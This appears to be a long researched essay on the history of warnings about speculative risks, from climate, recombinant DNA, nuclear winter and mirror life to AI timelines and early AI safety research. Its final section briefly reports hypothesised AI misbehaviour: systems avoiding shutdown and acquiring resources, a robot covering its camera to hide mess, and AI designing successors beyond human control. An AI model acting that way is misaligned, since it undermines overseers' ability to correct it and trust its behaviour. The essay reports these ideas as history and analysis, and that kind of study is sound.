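The dates depend on what counts as an argument and what counts as agreement. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, puts the gap between Arrhenius and something like a consensus at about eighty years in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. If we start instead with Plass, who answered the main objection and called climate change a possible problem for future generations, the gap to 1990 is only 34 years. Twelve years is too short for asteroids, because Helin and Shoemaker's search began before 1980. Climate science was still clearly the slowest. For decades, climate scientists lacked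 the instruments to test the idea, and few people had a reason to build them.

In all three cases, much of the crucial evidence came from people who were not looking for the danger. Arrhenius and Callendar wanted to explain the ice ages, weapons engineers measured infrared absorption, and oil prospectors found the crater. A funder who supported only research on the dangers would have missed most of this evidence. Someone also had to connect the evidence to the danger, which could take years when the evidence appeared in a journal or at a conference that the relevant specialists ignored.

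The early researchers were also wrong about important details. Callendar attributed mostly natural warming to human activity, and the ozone forecasts did not predict the hole over Antarctica. These errors did not discredit the warnings, because each warning rested on a mechanism that others could test separately. For example, Plass could answer Ångström's objection about the absorption of radiation without proving that the Earth had warmed.

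Agreement among scientists did not determine how quickly governments acted. In 1978, four countries restricted spray cans although nobody had observed any loss of ozone. By 1990, the evidence on carbon dioxide was much stronger than the ozone evidence had been, but emissions kept rising because most of the world's energy came from fossil fuels and nobody had a cheap substitute.

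## What happened when a warning was overstated or could not be settled?

The warnings about climate, ozone and asteroids are famous partly because they were right. Suppose ten out of 100 warnings are right, and historians write about nine of those ten but only nine of the 90 that were wrong. Someone who reads those histories will think that half of all warnings come true, when the real figure is one in ten. To find the real figure, we need a list of warnings compiled by someone who didn't know how they would turn out.

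### Counting false alarms

According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the sociologist Allan Mazur took 31 public controversies about technology and health between 1948 and 1971 from a book published in 1977, then reassessed them with a generation of further evidence. Eighteen of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from a government agency or a citizens' group. How hard people had pushed a warning in the press made no difference to whether it was right. But the list contains only warnings that became public controversies, so 18 out of 31 is a poor guide to speculative risks that hardly anyone has heard of.

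The European Environment Agency has published two volumes of case histories called *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, mostly about dangers that governments ignored. For the first volume, in 2001, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, and received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched for examples themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume. They used books, articles and interviews to collect 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

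They counted a case as genuine only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67 per cent confidence, that the risk did not exist. They relied on international expert reviews where these existed, then on national reviews, then on journal articles. Their list of cases gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
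| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | Measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | Saccharin |

The most expensive of the four false alarms began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the deadly virus of 1918. One of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but officials thought it would then take too long to distribute. The programme went ahead even though studies of six British volunteers and of monkeys suggested that the virus was mild. About 40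 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended it. The epidemic never came, but about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The government spent over $100 million on the programme and probably about as much again on the resulting lawsuits.

Hansen and Tickner started from a list of complaints, not a list of precautions, so their four false alarms out of 88 cases do not show that fewer than 5 per cent of precautions are mistaken. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 36, or 41 per cent. Their definition also excludes some harmful scares, such as the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism. Fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, but no government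 restricted the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner did not count the claim.

In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the statistician Louis Anthony Cox objected that an earlier version of the study classed very uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as measurements. Such a method would find few false alarms even if there were many. Hansen and Tickner admit that their judgements were partly subjective, and they published their classification so that others could check it. They also conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced and that missed dangers are far more common, but their count cannot support this because they did not search for missed dangers in the same way. They do show that an accusation of false alarm is weak evidence by itself, since the 88 cases included ozone loss and global warming.

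### Recombinant DNA

Biologists who worried in the 1970s about recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms, were also guarding against a danger nobody had observed. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and harm people, and Berg stopped the experiment. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces a first meeting on such hazards, in 1973, to Mertz's plan. Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues then showed that bacteria would copy foreign DNA as they multiplied, which made the technique useful to many more laboratories.

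In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists to postpone the experiments that worried them most, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding DNA from tumour viruses. They had no evidence that anyone had been harmed. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) reports that, as far as anyone can tell, biologists complied.

The following February, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under rules that matched the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants still wanted to defer the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 their recommendations became the basis of the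 rules for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

Researchers could then test whether parts of the danger were real. Most of them used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades. When volunteers swallowed it, it soon disappeared from their guts. In 1977, infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic.

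The most direct test used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the NIH put polyoma DNA into *E. coli* in a high-security laboratory, then fed the bacteria to mice or injected them. In 1979 they reported that the mice had not caught the virus. Critics pointed out that some of the recombinant DNA could still infect mice when researchers purified and injected it, but it was much less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its rules around the same time, and by the early 1980s it exempted most experiments from them.

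James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm had been needless. Berg agreed in 2007 that he and his colleagues had "overestimated the risks", AI Impacts reports, but said caution had been sensible when they had no data. Berg has the better argument, because the evidence that vindicated Watson came after the decision. The case for keeping strict rules weakened quickly once the results came in.

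Other critics think the Asilomar meeting was too narrow. The participants were nearly all scientists, with a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist. They carefully examined accidents, which proved to be a small danger, but left deliberate misuse in biological warfare off the agenda, along with human gene therapy. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, argued that they treated the issue as a technical problem with a technical solution. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained that threat. Leaving out biological warfare looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was secretly starting a large weapons programme that would use genetic engineering when the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty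 banning such weapons, came into force a month after the meeting.

Local government also helped settle the rules. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a public hearing on the evening the NIH announced its rules. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are both in Cambridge. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, and in February 1977 the city adopted stricter rules than the federal ones, including regular laboratory inspections.

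Historians returned to these events for the fiftieth anniversary in 2025. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which protected their freedom for a while but eventually made the public distrust them. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that local rules around Boston helped the biotechnology industry operate there. Both could be right if people trusted the rules they had helped write more than they trusted the scientists' assurances. But distrust of biotechnology has many causes, so it is hard to say how much of it began at Asilomar.

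Luis Campos, a historian who helped to organise an anniversary meeting at Asilomar, told Michigan Public (2025) that the original 1975 meeting had become a "mythical sort of event". The anniversary meeting brought together a broader group than the first. According to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*, participants discussed biological weapons, which the 1975 organisers had left out, and artificial intelligence.

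### Nuclear winter

The scientists who warned of nuclear winter could not test it in a laboratory. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would start enormous fires, whose smoke might block the Sun. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan (TTAPS) then calculated what this would do to the climate. They found that a 5,000-megaton war could lower temperatures in the middle of continents to between −15 and −25 °C, and that even 100 megatons could have a similar effect if the bombs fell on cities.

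The result depended above all on the amount of smoke. If there are *m* grams of smoke above each square metre of ground, and each gram blocks *k* square metres of light, the share of direct sunlight that gets through is

e^(−*k* × *m*).

In the 100-megaton case, TTAPS assumed 150 million tonnes of smoke, or about 0.6 grams per square metre if spread over the Northern Hemisphere. If each gram blocks 5 square metres, a rough but reasonable figure, 5 per cent of direct sunlight gets through (e^(−3)). With a third as much smoke, 37 per cent does. TTAPS had to estimate how much material in a city would burn, how sooty the smoke would be, how high it would rise and how quickly rain would remove it. An error in any of these estimates could make the difference between a dim day and near-darkness.

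Their climate model was also very simple. It treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds, seasons or coastlines, so the oceans could not warm the land. TTAPS acknowledged this and expected the oceans to moderate the cooling.

Sagan took the findings to the public before the paper appeared in *Science* on 23 December 1983. He described them in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, on 30 October, and a large conference in Washington began the next day. About a hundred scientists had discussed the work at a closed meeting in April, so it had received some scrutiny. Sagan also argued in *Foreign Affairs* that countries should cut their arsenals below the level that could trigger a climatic catastrophe. Nobody knew that level, because it depended on the estimates of smoke.

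In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, published a reappraisal in the same journal. In their three-dimensional model, winds carried heat from the oceans, smoke spread unevenly and rain washed some of it out. Summer temperatures over land in the middle northern latitudes fell by roughly 10–15 °C, far less than TTAPS had predicted, and winter temperatures fell less. Thompson and Schneider considered the original apocalyptic conclusions extremely unlikely and saw no sharp threshold. Some people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn".

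Many people took this to mean the danger had gone away, although a summer 10 °C colder than usual would ruin most grain harvests in the countries affected. An international group of scientists had concluded in 1985 that hunger after a nuclear war could kill more people than the explosions.

Sagan lost more credibility in 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of oil wells in Kuwait. He had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia. The smoke darkened and cooled the area around the Persian Gulf but mostly stayed low. He later listed the warning among his mistakes.

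The subject revived in 2007, when Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov used a modern climate model that could follow smoke for years rather than weeks. In the model, sunlight heated the smoke, which rose far above the rain clouds and stayed there. With 150 million tonnes of smoke, the world cooled by 7–8 °C on average and was still about 4 °C colder after ten years. A simulated war between India and Pakistan, with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs producing 5 million tonnes of smoke, cooled it by a little over 1 °C. Real fires have since supported the claim that sunlight can lift smoke this way. In 2017, smoke from forest fires in British Columbia rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres in two months as the Sun warmed it, and remained detectable for about eight months.

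Scientists still disagree about how much smoke from burning cities would reach the stratosphere, the layer above the rain clouds. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated a burning urban area and found that very little soot rose that high. Robock's group objected that they had chosen a suburb with too little to burn. In 2020 researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that either side could be right, depending on how densely the city was packed with fuel.

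The US National Academies reviewed the subject at Congress's request and published a report in June 2025. Their committee followed the chain from the choice of targets through fires, smoke and climate to food supplies, and found large uncertainties in it, especially about what would burn and how. It recommended collecting better data and comparing different groups' models on the same scenarios.

TTAPS exaggerated how cold it would get and stated too confidently how small a war could cause that cold. It was right that smoke could harm distant countries more than the explosions would, and it probably underestimated how long the effects would last. After more than forty years, the main question is still how much smoke there would be.

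### Mirror life

Nuclear weapons already existed when scientists warned of nuclear winter, but in December 2024 another group of scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody had made. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars instead.

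Thirty-eight scientists published the warning in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. Others had helped create synthetic cells or had studied immunity and plant disease.

The 38 scientists feared that natural defences would fail against a mirror bacterium because they depend on molecules that fit together. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, and might not detect reversed ones. Enzymes could not easily break the bacterium down, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It could therefore multiply inside people, animals and plants, or spread through soil and water with few natural enemies. The scientists thought making one was at least a decade away and would require major advances. They recommended that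 nobody try unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

One objection is that a mirror bacterium would starve because most food in nature has the wrong handedness. According to the report, however, some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and ordinary bacteria can grow on them. An engineer might also give the organism enzymes to digest ordinary sugars. This makes survival possible, but it does not show that mirror bacteria could compete with ordinary ones that can eat almost everything around them.

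Other scientists worry about the effect on useful research. Enzymes break down mirror-image proteins very slowly, so they could make long-lasting drugs. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, has stressed how far this work is from producing a living cell. The 38 scientists did not ask anyone to stop making mirror-image molecules, but making some of them would also be a step towards a mirror cell.

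During 2025 scientists discussed mirror life at meetings in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating it. Hardly anyone now argues for building a mirror bacterium. The current dispute is about how close researchers should come to building one, particularly whether they should make a mirror ribosome, the machine that would make mirror proteins. A mirror ribosome would make drug research much easier, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror cell.

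Researchers can test parts of the argument without making the organism. They can grow ordinary bacteria on nutrients without handedness and measure how much more slowly they grow, or expose immune cells to mirror-image proteins and see whether the cells respond. If the bacteria barely grew, or the immune cells responded strongly, the warning would be much weaker.

### What did the warnings cost?

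The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted about seven months for most experiments, and the strict rules lasted a few years. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard had to fly to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, to try to copy the human insulin gene under the required security. Their samples were contaminated, and they copied the rat insulin gene instead. Their competitors at Genentech succeeded that year with a gene they had built chemically, which the rules did not cover. Human insulin made by bacteria reached patients in 1982, so the rules probably did not delay it much. The rules also allowed research to continue, and the NIH could amend them whenever the evidence changed.

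Nobody had to stop any work because of nuclear winter, and climate scientists corrected the original forecast in less than three years. The correction harmed research on the subject more than the error did. After the most dramatic claim failed and the Cold War ended, few people funded or studied the rest of the theory for over fifteen years. Some of the experiments that the National Academies recommended in 2025, such as measuring the smoke from large fires, were possible in the 1980s. A more cautious campaign in 1983 might have attracted less attention, but researchers would have had less to retract.

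So far, the warning about mirror life has led a few laboratories to give up a project that most of them were years from completing. More research will be lost if funders also start to avoid mirror-image drugs. It makes sense to begin with a moratorium because it is easy to lift, while an escaped organism might be impossible to recall. Knowing when to end the moratorium will be harder. Berg's colleagues were able to feed altered bacteria to mice and relax the rules when the mice stayed healthy, but no experiment short of building a mirror bacterium could be as convincing. Scientists who support the moratorium could reduce this problem by saying now which results on nutrition and immunity would change their minds.

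## How early is too early to start?

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria thought that creating them was at least a decade away, which left researchers time to test the warning and act on it. If a risk is centuries away, researchers may not be able to do anything useful about it yet, and some AI researchers once thought this was true of the risks from AI.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 an interviewer asked Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Stanford and Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu, about fears that AI might wipe out humanity. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years and overcrowd it, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He repeated the comparison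 at a conference the next year, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. Both times, he was more concerned about AI's effect on jobs.

Ng thought that dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, though he admitted he didn't know. He pointed out that translation programs had read more text than any person could in a lifetime but still translated far worse than people. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Two years later, perhaps sooner than he expected, Google researchers working on translation introduced a new design, the transformer, which today's language models use.

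The usual reply to Ng is that how far off a danger is matters only relative to how long it takes to prepare for it. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord recalls the AI policy researcher Helen Toner's account of how people reasoned before ChatGPT. People who expected advanced AI in 10 to 20 years wanted to start preparing at once because it could take a long time, while those who saw no sign that it would arrive within 30 years thought such work was premature.

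If preparation takes 15 years and the danger is 100 years away, people can safely wait 85 years to start, but only five if the danger might be 20 years away. The Mars comparison also assumes plenty of warning, since settlers would see their population growing for generations. Many people who worry about AI doubt that there will be such clear warning.

But Ng also said that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. Even with a long lead time, someone who has no useful experiment or calculation to do gains little by starting early.

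### What to do early and what to leave

In 2014 Ord wrote an essay for the Global Priorities Project on when an hour of work to reduce existential risk does the most good. His main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to understand. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another danger was more urgent, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Later researchers would also have better tools.

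Some kinds of work are worth more when done early. Correcting a research community's direction early improves all its later work. People who learn a skill early have longer to use it. Recruitment can compound because recruits bring in others. Ord thought an hour of it could produce a hundred hours of later work. He warned that growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse, and that growth slows once the most interested people have joined.

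Ord's last reason for starting early was *serial depth*, the number of steps that people must complete one after another. Even a large crew can't build the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. If research on a risk has this structure, adding researchers later can't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this reason, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

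Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. If he meant both relative to the same later research, early work on growth or direction could be worth about a hundred times as much as early specific research. He had no data for either figure, so the hundredfold difference is also a guess.

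Ord also made exceptions for early specialist research. It may be necessary to learn whether a risk is credible and which parts of it matter. It can also give a subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, and it helps with fundraising and recruitment, because people lose interest in a cause that stays abstract. He still valued this research for its effect on later work rather than for solving the problem directly.

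These exceptions cover much of the early work on a speculative risk, because nobody yet knows whether the danger is real. A study that might show it isn't can keep a whole field from heading in the wrong direction. Recruiting before there are results to show is also risky, as the history of molecular nanotechnology suggests.

### Twenty years and five

A simple calculation with invented rates shows how much Ord's advice depends on the date. Suppose a line of research has a 10 per cent chance each year of becoming irrelevant. After *t* years, its expected value is 0.9^*t* of what it would be if the research were certain to stay relevant. Suppose also that a field grows by 10 per cent a year, and that effort spent on building it compounds at the same rate. After *t* years, the field is 1.1^*t* times its original size.

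| Years until the work is needed | Value of early research that survives | Growth of the field | Growth divided by surviving value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 6.7 times | 55 |
| 10 | 35% | 2.6 times | 7.4 |
| 5 | 59% | 1.6 times | 2.7 |
| 1 | 90% | 1.1 times | 1.2 |

Ord thought most of the risk from AI was then 25 to 35 years away. Over 25 years, these rates leave the research with 7 per cent of its value and make the field 11 times larger. That is close to his guesses that the research would keep under a tenth of its value and the field would become ten times larger.

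The case for building the field first is very strong with 20 years to go, but with only five, the advantage is small enough that other factors could reverse it. For example, new recruits need training and may not be productive in time. The advantage also depends on the rates. If both were 3 per cent instead of 10, the ratio at 20 years would be only 3.3.

The calculation leaves out serial depth, the number of research stages that must be done one after another. Serial depth can make it dangerous to put off research until the danger is near. A research programme with four such stages of three years each takes 12 years. A community that starts five years before the danger arrives will finish only one stage, even if it has spent the previous 15 years recruiting. It would have done better to put a few people on the early stages while the field was still small.

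### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for better information makes sense only if people can still act on it when it comes. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge argued that with new technologies they often can't. He explained that early in a technology's development, people can control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

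Arrhenius saw no reason to restrict fossil fuels while the world still burned relatively little of them, and by the time scientists agreed on the danger, the world depended on them.

Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to reverse, rather than try harder to predict the future. They could do this by keeping alternatives available and preferring technologies with low fixed costs. He was wary of projects that need a lot of capital, special infrastructure and many years to build, such as nuclear power stations, because mistakes in them take so long to correct. Genus and Stirling object that he did not explain how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could influence decisions when others have more power.

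Collingridge's dilemma applies to harmless technologies as well as dangerous ones, so it can't show that any particular risk deserves early attention. But it strengthens the case for taking precautions that need few resources while research continues. Collingridge's preference for flexibility also fits Ord's view that early effort should go into resources such as money and political influence, which people can redirect if they find they were worried about the wrong thing.

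### When will AI arrive?

In 2014, Ord took his dates from a survey that Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they asked 549 experts in four groups when AI would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and 170 replied. The median date for a 50 per cent chance of this was 2040. Among the 100 most cited AI researchers it was 2050, but only 29 of them replied, and people who shared Ng's view may have been less likely to do so.

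The median respondent also gave such AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2022, eight years after Ord's essay. It did not, but anyone who took the survey seriously in 2014 had some reason to prepare for an early date as well as for 2040.

The forecasts of 2026 are much further apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May the median expert on its panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a much earlier date for a major step, the "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Daniel Kokotajlo, one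 of the forecasters, moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

| Forecaster | What AI would have to do | Median date | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all respondents | Most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | 27 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most cited researchers | The same | 2050 | 37 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | 24 |
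| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 | 21 |
| Ord | Be able to take over the world if misaligned, and double the rate of scientific progress | 2038 | 12 |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 4 |

The panel used a much more demanding definition than the one used in 2013, so its median of 2050 doesn't show that expert opinion has hardly moved since then. Müller and Bostrom noted that people tend to predict advanced AI is about 25 years away, no matter when they make the prediction, and the panel's experts put it 24 years away.

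There is some evidence that the panel underestimates how fast AI will progress. The experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. However, fast progress on software tasks does not show that AI will soon do every office job.

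The early forecasts have weaknesses too. The AI Futures Project said in August 2026 that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. One of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at only 60 per cent because he thought the group's model was overconfident. Forecasters also keep revising their dates, which generally moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026).

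Finding the right expert would not remove the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an earlier paper on the same panel, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Even the slower forecasts give little support to Ng's timescale of hundreds of years. The panel's experts gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 if it arrives this century, or roughly 20 per cent overall. They gave about the same chance that it would not arrive before 2100.

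### Planning without a date

At the rates in the earlier calculation, someone who expects AGI in 24 years should still put most effort into building the field. Someone who expects it in two years should mostly do direct research, because that research would keep 81 per cent of its value and the field would grow by only a fifth.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises planning for a wide range of dates instead of choosing between early and late ones. His 80 per cent interval for AI that transforms the world runs from 3 to 100 years. In August 2026 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median was still 2038 but that he couldn't rule out the next nine months. He warns governments not to pick whichever credible date suits them. A mayor told that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because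 they probably won't until it is too late to do much.

Ord recommends that governments and universities do more to prepare for an early arrival of transformative AI. People who already work on AI risk may be making the opposite mistake, by neglecting projects that take five years or more. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect and that there is a 1 in 5 chance transformative AI arrives first. The book therefore keeps 80 per cent of its expected value, and is still the better choice if it would otherwise do at least 1.25 times as much good as a quicker project. A project that takes 12 years, his median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI, keeps about half its value and has to be twice as good as a quicker one. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after this adjustment.

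Ord is also more favourable to direct work than he was in 2014. He expects AI safety and governance to attract more people later, so an extra researcher makes more difference now. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance that a slow project finishes too late.

A late arrival would also mean different governments and perhaps different leading companies. Ord therefore advises against plans that depend heavily on present conditions. American restrictions on chip exports, for instance, might slow China for a few years but push it to build a strong chip industry by 2035. He also advises against naming a single year in public, because people may dismiss the whole subject if that year passes uneventfully.

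One reader of *Broad Timelines* objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that most people should still focus on early dates. They argued that it is easier to plan for a world like today's, that an early arrival would be more dangerous, and that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. They also gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. At those odds, a five-year project would lose half its expected value instead of a fifth. Ord's advice to keep such projects therefore depends partly on his own forecast, even though he offers it as a way to plan without trusting any single forecast.

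## What did early work on AI risk achieve, and what did it miss?

When Ord first compared early work with late work in 2014, only a few dozen people studied catastrophic risks from AI, though others had been warning about intelligent machines for more than sixty years. We can now compare many of those warnings with the behaviour of real AI systems, but the warnings about the worst outcomes concern systems that nobody has built.

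### Warnings without research

In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, another mathematician, raised a more specific concern in *Science* in 1960, that a machine might act so fast that its operators would notice they had given it the wrong goal too late to stop it. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose draughts program had learned to play better than he did, replied in the same journal that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own. His reply was a good answer to fears of a rebellion, but it missed Wiener's point that a machine can do harm by pursuing exactly the goal it was given.

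In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. He thought a self-improving machine would soon far surpass people in intelligence, but he was hopeful about this, and began his article by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

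None of the three proposed an experiment, and for decades no machine was capable enough to test their ideas on. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first to bring about superhuman AI sooner. He soon decided that such AI would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to preventing a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Both institutes were small and worked mostly on philosophy and mathematics, outside ordinary AI research.

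### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a group of leading AI researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, who later compared fears of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, chosen partly because the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA was held there.

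*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The panel nevertheless favoured more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Some members also wanted to define an intelligence explosion better, so that researchers could work out how likely one was. The panel was thus willing to see people study an idea that it did not accept. But it also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and that scientists felt comfortable about the issue, and the interim report gave no argument for that confidence.

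The scepticism was understandable in 2009, when AI researchers openly called their own progress disappointing. About five years later, Selman wrote in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. The advance came from neural networks, which learn from examples. Selman noted that many researchers had given up on them and had not predicted their success. He still listed common sense as an unsolved problem. For example, if a large ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of Styrofoam, a machine needs common sense to tell whether "it" means the ball or the table. Within about five years, language models were answering most questions of this kind.

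The panel did better on misuse. It thought criminals and hostile governments might one day use AI in malware and intrusions, and recommended defensive research before there was evidence of such use. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that state-backed hackers had used its model Claude to carry out much of a spying campaign.

### From a book to a research agenda

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the older arguments to a wide audience. He argued that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Philosophers call the second claim *instrumental convergence*. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, brought AI researchers and people from the small institutes together in Puerto Rico. Thousands of people signed the open letter on research priorities that came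 out of the meeting. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, and it soon awarded about $7 million to 37 projects.

Researchers still needed problems they could work on. Selman pointed out that biologists in 1975 could physically contain their experiments, while AI researchers had no agreed equivalent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, helped by describing the danger as a set of ordinary engineering problems. They imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer, or covers its camera so that it sees no mess. They asked how people could supervise the robot without checking everything it did, how it could try new methods without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket, and how it would cope in a building unlike the one it had trained in. Researchers could study these problems in small existing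 systems, whether or not they believed in superintelligence.

By May 2023, concern about extinction had reached the heads of the leading AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but included no specific proposals.

In July 2026, the signatories of a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down AI development if that became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stressed that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. They worried mainly that AI systems might soon design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them, which is close to Good's idea of 1965.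 Amodei, Olah and John Schulman, three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*, signed the letter.

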